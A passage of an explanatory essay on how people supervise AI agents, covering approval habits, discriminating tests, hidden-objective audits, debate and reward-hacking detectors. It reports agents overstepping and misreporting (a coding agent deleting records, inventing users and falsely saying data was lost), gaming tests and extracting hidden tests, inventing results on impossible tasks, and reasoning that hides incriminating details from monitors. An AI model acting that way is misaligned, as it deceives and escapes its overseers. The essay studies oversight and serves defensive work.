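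Delegation can give better results on average even when the agent sometimes makes bad choices. Suppose human staff solve 60 problems a week, while the agent solves 100 in a week of password resets and 50 in a week of complaints. If one week in five brings complaints, the agent averages 90. But if it also wipes customer records in one week in 1,000, and this does as much harm as leaving 50,000 problems unsolved, its average effectively drops by 50 to 40, so the managers would do better with their staff.

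An agent may also have a different *reach*, meaning that it faces different decisions than the principal would. In another of the paper's examples, Alice can open any of three boxes of gains and losses, while Bob can open those three and two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice expects to gain 0.67 per decision and Bob 1.9. Alice should therefore delegate to Bob even if he keeps a fee of 1. If the extra boxes contained large losses that Bob was willing to risk, his reach would be a reason not to delegate to him.

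These calculations don't solve Wentworth's problem, because the principal has to estimate how the agent will behave and how much harm its mistakes will do. Managers who don't know the agent can wipe records will expect it to solve 90 problems a week, and will think delegating is a good decision until the records disappear.

### Doctors, mechanics and AI systems

Patients and car owners also delegate work they don't understand. If a car runs well after a repair, its owner still doesn't know whether it needed the expensive new part. People deal with this by relying on reputation, second opinions and liability, none of which requires them to understand the work.

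Reputation also works as a check on AI systems for faults that users can see. A popular model has far more customers than any mechanic, so news of a problem can spread quickly. But a good reputation is weak evidence about faults that customers can't see. Wentworth's *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* describes a portable air conditioner that has a serious design flaw but an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 stars. Its single hose blows air from the room out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. The buyer feels a cool breeze and may never realise how much better a model with two hoses would work.

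Official ratings don't fully solve this problem. In *Preregistration*, his plan for a test to settle a dispute with Christiano about air conditioners, Wentworth notes that the US efficiency rating gives 80 percent of its weight to conditions only 3°F (1.6°C) warmer outside than inside. Air leaking in does little harm in those conditions, but much more on a hot day. A buyer who compares ratings is relying on a proxy, as is a company that chooses an AI system by its benchmark scores. An AI system's record also goes out of date when its developer updates or replaces the system, while a good mechanic's skill usually changes slowly.

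Second opinions are less useful with AI systems than with doctors, because AI systems may share the same weaknesses. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that research agents can share weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so their errors can be correlated. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss a type of fault 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss it about 10 percent of the time, and adding more copies of the same model will hardly help. Doctors may also share mistaken beliefs, but two doctors differ more than two copies of one model do.

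Liability gives doctors a reason to be careful even when patients can't check their work, because doctors can lose money or their licence. An AI system has neither to lose, so any penalty has to fall on its developer or user. This can encourage them to be careful, but only if someone notices the harm and can trace its cause. The discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* includes the example of an expensive product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. It fails at launch, and the worker who built one backup connector can't tell, even in hindsight, whether they did their job properly. Failures may be just as hard to trace when many AI agents contribute to a project, and the supervisor who approved the work may take the blame for a fault they had no way of recognising.

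## How do supervisors check an AI agent's goal during and after the work?

Supervisors can check an agent before it starts, while it works and after it finishes. Researchers have asked developers what they do at each stage, and there are now records of how often users approve, interrupt and correct their agents. Most of these checks catch work that is visibly going wrong. A supervisor usually needs a check designed specifically to tell whether the agent pursued the intended goal or a proxy.

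### What experienced developers do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Nearly all of them used agents several times a week at work. Confidentiality rules made developers at other companies reluctant to take part, so 12 of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. The participants were mostly experienced programmers at well-resourced firms, so other people probably find oversight harder than they did.

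Before the agent had done anything, some supervisors wrote standing instructions, limited what it could do without permission, and listed things it must never delete. Others left the default settings alone, and several felt they had little control over the agent whatever they did. Many then planned the work with the agent and split it into small pieces that they could test separately.

The supervisors studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched the agent work. Most never read its reasoning during the run, and the few who looked at it only skimmed. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The researchers suspect that live monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small.

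Participants talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect them to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. Participants took longer to understand an agent's code than their own, and they had to do another full review after each correction because the agent might have changed something else.

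To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agreed plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

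Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary because there is more work than anyone could fully check. But each shortcut replaces the intended goal with something easier to inspect, so the supervisor ends up relying on a proxy, as the agent does. An agent that games its tests will pass a review that relies on them. Some participants recognised this problem, and one argued that people could ignore the code entirely if they took full responsibility for making the tests capture what the designer wanted. That would require a complete specification, which people rarely have.

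### How often people step in

Live monitoring was more common in a later survey. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The respondents came from 25 countries, and 64 percent lived in the United States. The researchers recruited them through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, too fast or otherwise unreliable. The sample doesn't represent developers in general. The contrast with the interviews also doesn't prove that habits changed in a year, since "watching output" could mean anything from reading every step to glancing at a second screen.

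Supervisors in this sample most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 percent). Just over half intervened because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, or had changed more than they asked, and only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky command.

In the survey, 65 percent of respondents wanted the agent to stop on its own and check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous.

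Logs of real use suggest that agents seldom ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, with data up to September 2026. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns (a turn is one user message and the agent's response). Users objected in about half of the turns in these sessions. They interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent, and in another 45.7 percent they corrected the work, rejected it or reported a failure after the agent had finished.

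These developers chose to log their sessions publicly, so they may be unusually engaged. A language model also classified which messages were pushback. Even so, the logs are good evidence that people who use agents don't simply accept whatever they get.

However, users only push back on faults they can see, and a security weakness usually has no visible effect while the program runs normally. Users objected about as often when the agent had written at least 99 percent of the code as when they and the agent had both written it. But an automated scanner found that the agent-written sessions introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared sessions and 0.12 for sessions in which people wrote all the code. The kinds of project may explain some of the difference.

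Watching an agent work can also reveal preferences that users hadn't stated. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), some people who had asked a browser agent to buy toothpaste mentioned a brand only after they saw it choosing one they didn't want. Others intervened when the agent was stuck in a loop, or before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo. Someone who reads only the final receipt would learn about the wrong brand too late to change the order.

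Experienced users seem to supervise differently from beginners. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. According to Anthropic, beginners approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That would be sensible for errors that are visible and reversible, but it offers no protection against silent defects, because nothing prompts the user to step in.

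A drop in interventions is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic found that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agent may have needed less help, or people may have paid less attention. Anthropic also reported that the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which favours the first explanation, although the company was measuring its own product.

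### Do people read what they approve?

Many agents can ask permission before they run a command or edit a file. This lets the supervisor stop each action, but it also produces many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of them.

A perfectly attentive user would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they look at plans more closely. But a plan combines many decisions, and rejecting any one of them may mean rejecting the whole plan. A user who objected to each decision 3 percent of the time, independently, would also reject about 39 percent of plans with 16 decisions.

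Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests.

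Anthropic published these results to announce an automated check that replaces most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had less reason to care what happened to the project, because it wasn't theirs. They might have done better if they had known the study was about dangerous commands, but supervisors at work don't get that warning either. Even if people did much better than the 86 percent false approval rate in the study, they could still miss most of the dangerous commands.

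Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of respondents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Quick approval can be reasonable for routine actions. More worryingly, knowing of a security or privacy incident involving agents evidently wasn't enough to make many developers review requests closely. Of those who knew of one, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavier users hear about more incidents and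 see more requests.

Reviewers of finished code also approve more as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed *pull requests* from AI agents during 2025. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before it is added to a project. Reviewers approved 30.1 percent in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

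Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had become habituated, approving more by reflex and inspecting less. Another possible explanation is that the agents improved. All four of the main agents in the study received updates that year, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence against this explanation. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. That rules out a general rise in leniency, but we would expect the same result if only the agents' code had improved. The study didn't measure how many faults the reviewers let through, so it can't show which explanation is right.

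### Approving every step and getting the wrong result

Even a supervisor who reads every request may approve a series of actions that each seem reasonable but together lead to a bad result. Suppose the support desk's agent asks the manager before closing each ticket. It has sent the customer a relevant help article, and the customer hasn't complained, so the manager approves. After 100 such approvals, half the customers still have their problem. The manager couldn't see this from any single request, because the fault was in how the agent handled the tickets as a group.

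*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts a Fortune report about an entrepreneur who was using Replit's coding agent to build software on top of a database of business contacts. He had set limits, with the most important in capital letters, and the agent worked well enough for eight days. On the ninth day, it deleted 1,206 executives' records and invented 4,000 users to cover the damage. It then falsely told him that the lost data could not be recovered.

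Huang argues that the entrepreneur authorised a task, while the agent chose individual operations and the harm appeared in the outcome. Each operation was plausible alone, but the system never checked whether the entrepreneur had meant to authorise the whole sequence. Huang says an approval log could list dozens of permissions without showing what they would lead to.

The incident supports only part of this argument. Huang doesn't say that the entrepreneur approved each step, so it isn't a case of step-by-step approval failing. Deleting the records was the sort of action that permission requests are designed to catch, though they work only if the person reading them realises that the data is real. Approval would have been less useful against the invented users, because adding records to a database is a normal part of building software.

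A supervisor could have caught that only by looking at the outcome. Checking that the database still contained plenty of records might have been reassuring, since the agent had just added 4,000. Looking up ten real executives by name would have revealed the loss immediately. Both checks take about a minute, but only the second shows whether the data is intact.

### What makes a test informative?

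The same reasoning applies to an agent's goal, and Bayes' rule shows how much a discriminating test reveals. Let p be the supervisor's suspicion, before the test, that the agent is pursuing a proxy. Let a be the chance of seeing a particular result if the agent is pursuing the intended goal, and b the chance of seeing it if the agent is pursuing the proxy. After that result, the suspicion becomes

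p · b / (p · b + (1 − p) · a).

Suppose a support manager begins with a 10 percent suspicion that the agent just wants to close tickets. The manager checks that it closed yesterday's password resets. The agent would pass this test 95 percent of the time whether or not the suspicion is right, so passing leaves the suspicion at 10 percent. It would still be 10 percent after a hundred such passes, although the manager would probably feel much more confident in the agent.

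Now the manager checks the ticket from the customer who wanted a password reset and mentioned a double charge in his last line. An agent that wants to solve problems looks into the charge 95 percent of the time. One that wants to close tickets does so only 20 percent of the time. If the agent passes, the suspicion falls to

0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.875,

or about 2.3 percent. If it fails, the suspicion rises to 64 percent. It doesn't reach 100 percent because well-intentioned agents sometimes fail too, and they were much more common to begin with.

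| What the manager sees | Chance under the intended goal | Chance under the proxy | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent closes the password resets | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Agent looks into the double charge | 95% | 20% | 2.3% |
| Agent ignores the double charge | 5% | 80% | 64% |
| Agent looks into the charge, but could tell it was a test | 95% | 80% | 8.6% |

The last row shows why keeping the test secret matters. An agent whose goal is to close tickets will usually behave well on a ticket it recognises as a test, so a pass is very little evidence that it has the right goal.

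Several good tests are better than one. Passing three independent tests like the double charge would reduce the suspicion to about 0.1 percent. But three tickets that all mention a double charge in the last line aren't independent, because an agent may have learned only to look for double charges.

The manager can also learn a lot from a few phone calls. Suppose the manager starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the agent is following plan B, which solves half the tickets it closes, rather than plan A, which solves 80 out of every 90 it closes. The manager then calls five customers at random. If all five say their problem is solved, the suspicion falls to about 0.6 percent. If only three do, it rises to about 29 percent. The manager has to choose the customers, because the agent could pick satisfied ones.

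These percentages are invented, and a real supervisor could only guess at them. Guessing still helps, because the supervisor has to ask how a proxy-seeking agent would behave on the test. If it would do just as well as an agent with the intended goal, the test isn't worth running for this purpose. The calculation also covers only two explanations. An agent that ignores the double charge may instead have misread the ticket or may not have access to billing records, so a failed test is a reason to investigate further.

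### Three ways to separate the goal from the proxy

The most practical discriminating test for software is a *held-back test*, which the supervisor writes but doesn't show to the agent. A sorting program that only stores the answers to its ten visible tests will fail on ten new lists, while one that sorts the lists should pass.

Even when an agent has tried to solve the task properly, its program can do worse on held-back tests than on visible ones, because the agent has usually fixed it until it passed the visible ones. Supervisors therefore learn more from which tests fail than from how many. Failing on an unusual case, such as an empty list, may be an ordinary mistake, but a program that can't sort 5, 4, 6 probably has no general method for sorting.

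Supervisors have to keep held-back tests out of the agent's reach, since GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden tests during METR's evaluation. A held-back test also becomes as uninformative as a visible one once a supervisor tells the agent exactly which input failed, because the agent can write a special case for that input. It is safer to restate the requirement, such as "the program must sort any list of whole numbers", and keep some tests in reserve.

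Supervisors can also *change the conditions* so that the goal and the proxy no longer coincide, as the CoinRun researchers did by moving the coin. At the support desk, the manager could include familiar-looking tickets from customers whose accounts are locked for a reason that a password reset won't fix. Closing these tickets after a reset would leave the problem unsolved. The changed task should be about as hard as the original. If it is much harder, the agent may fail because it isn't capable enough, and the manager will learn nothing about its goal.

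A supervisor can also set an *impossible task*, such as summarising an empty file. An agent with the intended goal should report that the task can't be done, while one that wants to appear successful has a reason to invent a result. Suppose the first kind of agent claims success 1 percent of the time, by mistake, and the second kind does so half the time. If the supervisor initially sees a 10 percent chance that the agent is the second kind, a claim of success raises that to 85 percent. A report that the task can't be done lowers it only to 5.3 percent, because the second kind of agent also gives that report half the time.

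Impossible tasks are therefore much more useful for detecting a bad agent than for confirming that an agent is good. They are also easy to set, and models do fail them, as Claude Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's tests. But supervisors should check that the task is impossible and that the instructions allow the agent to say so. If a prompt requires an answer in every field, that may be part of the reason the agent invents one.

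All three methods require the supervisor to have some idea of what the proxy might be. The manager tested for closed tickets because the desk rewarded them. If the agent had instead learned to please customers who write in capital letters, none of these tickets would have revealed it.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic test of whether people could find a model's wrong goal without knowing what to look for. The researchers gave a language model a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. They first trained it on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. One supposed error was favouring recipes with chocolate, and the model added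 chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The model also exploited errors it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it seemed to have learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

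The successful teams looked for odd behaviour, used prompts designed to make the model reveal more than it normally would, and searched the training data for documents that might explain what they had seen. They also used *sparse autoencoders*, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to look for signs of what the model was responding to.

An ordinary supervisor is in much the same position as the fourth team. People who use a commercial agent can see what it does, but not its weights or training data. Because only one team had such limited access, the exercise can't show how much of its failure was due to that limit and how much to chance or skill. But it does suggest that the most useful evidence about a model's goal may be available only to the company that made it.

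In other respects, the exercise was easier than ordinary supervision. The teams were specialists with time set aside for the search, and they knew there was something to find. The researchers had also created the objective partly by training the model on documents that described it, so the training data contained unusually clear evidence of it. A proxy that a model picks up by accident from millions of rewards might leave no evidence that is so easy to search for.

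Supervisors do have one advantage over the teams. They know what they wanted from the work and may see the same agent do it for months. A cook who finds chocolate in a risotto recipe could ask for ten more savoury dishes and see how often chocolate turns up. The cook would then know the model's habit and could stop using its recipes. But the cook still wouldn't know that the model was trying to please a reward model, or what else it might do for the same reason.

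## Can other AI systems do the noticing?

Checking an agent takes time and attention, and a supervisor may have little of either when the agent works all day. A second AI system could do some of the checking by criticising finished work, debating another model about which answer is right, or reading the record of the agent's actions and flagging anything that looks like specification gaming. All three save effort, but the supervisor still needs to know what the work was for.

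| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the supervisor still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Points out possible faults in finished work | Whether each alleged fault is real, and whether it matters |
| Debate | Two models argue for different answers | Which arguments bear on the question, and whether either answer is what they wanted |
| Detector | Reads the agent's record and estimates how likely it is that the agent gamed the task | What counts as gaming in this job, and how to investigate a flag |

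### Critics and debaters

The programmers in the experiment with planted faults mostly struggled to think of a case that would expose a fault, and an AI critic can suggest one. For the gym's billing program, the critic might point to a charge with an equal refund. The supervisor doesn't need to have thought of refunds, but must know that the total should be zero. If the critic finds nothing, the program may still be wrong. OpenAI tried critics on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024. People found more faults with their help, but the code critics reported some faults that didn't exist.

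Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two models argue for different answers and attack each other's claims, and a judge picks the winner. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when an opponent points it out. But the judge can only choose between the models' two answers. If the models debate whether to close a support ticket or escalate it, both may fail to mention that the manager wanted such tickets left open.

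*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from the early debate experiments. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on a reading-comprehension test. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker models judge when the text was hidden from them. When there was no hidden text, however, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge for an answer without a debate.

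Carro and colleagues have since run experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In one pair, about supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that US policy had limited an existing market for them, and the false one was that it had only explored the idea. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject.

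Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate, so more than four in ten verdicts were still wrong. In a comparison group, a single adviser argued for one of the two answers, sometimes the wrong one, and accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group finished about nine points ahead of the adviser group. Its own gain was larger, at 16 points, because it started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts by vote raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, but having people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

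Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave less consistent results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop wasn't statistically significant.

The debaters in these experiments argued plainly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side uses rhetorical tricks. They had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, rely on logical fallacies, or anchor the argument to an early claim. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong.

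The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. They also told the models to use the tricks. A model trained to win debates might discover them by itself, for the same reason that training on human approval can reward convincing errors, but this study didn't test that.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. That effect looks larger than the effect of the tricks. However, every debate about a given story used the same speaking order, so the gap could also arise if two of the four stories were easier. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Telling judges to concentrate on such evidence might help, though better judges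 may simply have been more likely to mention it.

### A more confident judge isn't necessarily a better one

A debate can make a judge more confident without making them more accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 judges are right both before and after a debate, but the number who feel sure enough to act on their verdict without further checks rises from 50 to 90. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, judges act on 36 wrong verdicts after the debate, up from 20 before it. Similarly, the checklist interface for web agents didn't help people catch more mistakes, but those who accepted wrong answers were more confident when they used it.

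Carro and colleagues report that debate improved accuracy, so it did more than reassure people. More confident verdicts were also somewhat more likely to be right. Across the debates they pooled for this analysis, 61.3 percent of all verdicts were right, compared with 75 percent of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A supervisor who acted only on those high-confidence verdicts would still be wrong a quarter of the time, and would have to settle the other 72 percent of cases some other way. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a debate has worked just because the answer now seems obvious.

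### Detectors that read the agent's record

Unlike critics and debaters, which give a person something to judge, a detector makes the first judgement itself. It reads the record of an agent's actions and scores how likely it is that the agent gamed the task.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined 11 public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 entries for such detectors. They tested six inexpensive language models on 5,021 records from six of the datasets. About half the records contained gaming, such as a program that stores the expected answers or an agent that rewrites the test it has to pass. Each detector read the task and the response, then estimated the probability of gaming as a percentage.

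Qwen 3.5 Flash ranked the records best, with an *AUROC* of 0.962. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen gamed record higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the most accurate when the threshold for a flag was 50 percent. It classified 93.4 percent of the records correctly and wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of the clean ones, which implies it caught about 89 percent of the gamed ones. The weakest detector, GPT-5 Nano, wrongly flagged 35.3 percent of the clean records.

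These scores depend on the accuracy of the labels that define a correct answer, which Quan and colleagues took from the original datasets. People had checked the labels of 936 records, or 19 percent, and a language model had checked another 2,146. A fixed rule had determined the labels of 334 more. For example, a record in this group counted as gaming if the agent's new version of a test file no longer checked which numbers the answer used. For the remaining 1,605, nobody had checked the labels after producing the examples.

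The better detectors did worst on the 936 records that people had checked. Gemini's accuracy was 82.5 percent on these records and 95.9 percent on the rest, and the share of gaming it caught was 28 percentage points lower. The detectors may do better on the rest partly because those examples are more obvious, or because a language model tends to agree with labels that another model has approved. But the 936 records are also the only ones in which agents use tools over many steps, and such records can be long and hard to follow. The benchmark can't separate these explanations. In either case, 82.5 percent is a better guide than 93.4 percent for anyone who wants to monitor an agent at work.

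### Whose idea of gaming?

RH-Detect prompts the detector for the probability "that the user would want you to flag this as a potential reward hack". The detector therefore has to estimate what the user intended from the record alone. It can spot a rewritten test easily, because almost no user would approve of one. The four stronger detectors that read all six datasets correctly classified 98 to 100 percent of the records in the category for tampering with reward code.

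Detection is much harder when the goal is unstated. Suppose a support agent sends a customer a help article, hears nothing for a week and closes the ticket. One manager would call this tidy and another would call it gaming. If the manager's rule about silent customers isn't in the record, the detector can only guess what it is, as the agent had to, and may make the same assumption.

The benchmark doesn't measure how well detectors guess what a user wants, since it scores their answers against the datasets' labels rather than an actual user's wishes. Supervisors can help by giving the detector the full specification, including exclusions and borderline examples. But they can't include standards they haven't formed yet, and criteria drift suggests there will usually be some.

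Training a detector on known examples doesn't guarantee that it will recognise unfamiliar ones. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. Its AUROC improved on five of the test datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other. Training on multiple-choice examples of gaming made the model nearly perfect on similar questions but reduced it to guessing on ordinary records.

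### What happens when the agent's reasoning is missing

A record usually contains the agent's actions and its written explanations of them. The explanations are useful to a detector, but an agent could leave out incriminating details. OpenAI has already reported that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

The June 2026 study by Belenky and colleagues measured how much a detector can depend on this text. They trained a model of about 14 million parameters on a laptop, using records of agents working at a command line. The model turns each record into a point in space, and training moves records of the same kind closer together. A simple classifier then separates gamed records from clean ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean records, it caught 83 percent of the gaming. A much larger language model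 did worse with comparable information, and the researchers estimate the small detector cost about a ten-thousandth as much per record.

When the detector was given only the agent's commands and the computer's output, without the agent's reasoning, it caught 8.5 percent of the gaming at the same false-alarm rate. A second detector, trained from the start without the reasoning, caught 23 percent. It did better on agents that inspected the program that would check their work, but missed many that only listed and opened files, as an honest agent would. Removing the reasoning had less effect on large language models, which caught 62 percent of the gaming with it and 44 percent without it.

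The reasoning in these records may have been unusually revealing, because the experimenters had told the agents to cheat. Another model had rewritten the text to remove mentions of that instruction, but Belenky and colleagues still found apparent traces of it in a third of the rewritten records and discarded those. In RH-Detect, removing the reasoning had a much smaller effect. It lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950, left GPT-5 Nano's unchanged and improved that of a smaller Qwen model. Detectors therefore vary greatly in how much they depend on the agent's reasoning, and a supervisor can measure a detector's dependence by testing it on records with the reasoning removed.

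### False alarms when gaming is rare

About half of the records in RH-Detect contain gaming. In ordinary work the share is probably far lower, and this changes what a flag means. Let q be the share of records that contain gaming, h the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean records that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

h · q / (h · q + f · (1 − q)).

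The small detector from the June study has an h of 0.83 and an f of 0.05 when it can read the agent's reasoning. For 10,000 records, this gives:

| Records with gaming | Gaming caught | Gaming missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,150 | 850 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 830 | 170 | 450 | 65% |
| 1% | 83 | 17 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 500 | 2% |

The detector has the same error rates in every row. False alarms outnumber correct flags whenever gaming affects fewer than about 5.7 percent of records, because there are so many clean records to flag by mistake. A detector with Gemini's error rates in RH-Detect would do better. When 1 percent of records contain gaming, it would catch 89 cases and raise 218 false alarms, so about 71 percent of its flags would still be wrong.

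Even so, the detector saves a lot of work. If a person needs ten minutes to check a record, the 578 flags in the 1 percent row take about 96 hours, while all 10,000 records would take nearly 1,700. The supervisor also finds gaming in one in seven flagged records, compared with one in a hundred records overall, which should make it easier to stay alert. But after six false alarms in a row, a supervisor may dismiss the seventh flag without reading it properly.

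The supervisor also has to decide what to do about the 9,422 records that the detector didn't flag, which include 17 cases of gaming. A random sample of 200 of them would contain no gaming about 70 percent of the time, so finding none is only weak evidence that the detector missed none. The supervisor would learn more about how often the detector misses gaming by adding 50 records with known gaming and counting how many it flags, provided that the planted cases resemble the real ones.

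### Asking an agent to check its own work

An even simpler option for a supervisor who uses a coding agent is to ask the same agent, or another one, whether the code is right. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* with ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They collected 109 wrong programs from each model and paired each one with a correct program it had written for the same request. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 programs without being told which model had written them. It could write and run its own tests before accepting or rejecting a program.

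On average, the reviewers were right 53 percent of the time. Seven of the ten accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs. The other three, all GPT models, accepted fewer of the wrong programs, 40 to 55 percent, but also rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong program and accepted the correct one in only 19 percent of pairs.

The three GPT reviewers were much more lenient with their own programs. They accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong programs, compared with 37 to 52 percent of other models' wrong programs. They also rejected fewer of their own correct programs, 14 to 34 percent compared with 45 to 61 percent. They accepted more of their own work whether or not it was right, so they weren't any better at judging it. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a smaller difference, accepting 91 percent of its own wrong programs and 75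 percent of other models'.

The researchers had removed identifying details, so the reviewers can't have relied on a name. More likely, a model that misreads a request while writing code misreads it the same way while reviewing that code or writing tests for it. Asking an agent "are you sure this is right?" therefore gives the supervisor very little new information. A review by a different model is more independent, but in this experiment it was far too unreliable to replace other checks.

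The test was hard because every wrong program had been submitted as finished, so its author had probably already fixed the easiest mistakes. The researchers also counted a program as correct if it passed a fixed set of hidden tests, so a reviewer may sometimes have rejected a "correct" program for a fault that the tests didn't cover. Neither point makes the reviewers more useful to a supervisor, who mainly needs help with the mistakes that an agent has missed.

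### What a supervisor can hand over

Agents do perform better when an outside check tells them their work has failed. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before, and the agents completed 51 percent of the series. When the researchers ran hidden tests after each request, told the agent only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair the work, completion rose to 59 percent.

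Wrong verdicts did little harm when they were uncommon. In a related experiment, randomly rejecting one in ten correct pieces of work lowered completion by at most 2 points, because nearly all the needless repairs left the code working. Rejecting half of the correct work cancelled most of the benefit. A false alarm therefore takes little effort to resolve if the agent can recheck its own code, but a lot if a person has to investigate. The strict GPT reviewers rejected about half of the correct programs, which is too many even when the agent does the rechecking.

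Supervisors can reasonably let AI systems read large numbers of records and sort them by how suspicious they look. Running one detector over the whole RH-Detect test cost less than $5. AI systems can also look for known tricks such as altered tests, suggest awkward cases for a person to judge, and report the results of tests written by others. In each of these jobs, a mistake by the AI either wastes some time or leaves the supervisor where they would have been without it, as long as nobody treats the absence of a flag as approval.

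Current AI reviewers can't guarantee that the work they don't flag is sound, and a model is an especially weak check on its own work. AI reviewers also can't settle what a person wanted when the person hasn't said. A reviewer could sort 10,000 closed tickets in an afternoon, but the manager still has to decide whether a problem counts as solved when the customer never answered.

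## What skills does a supervisor need, and can they be learned?

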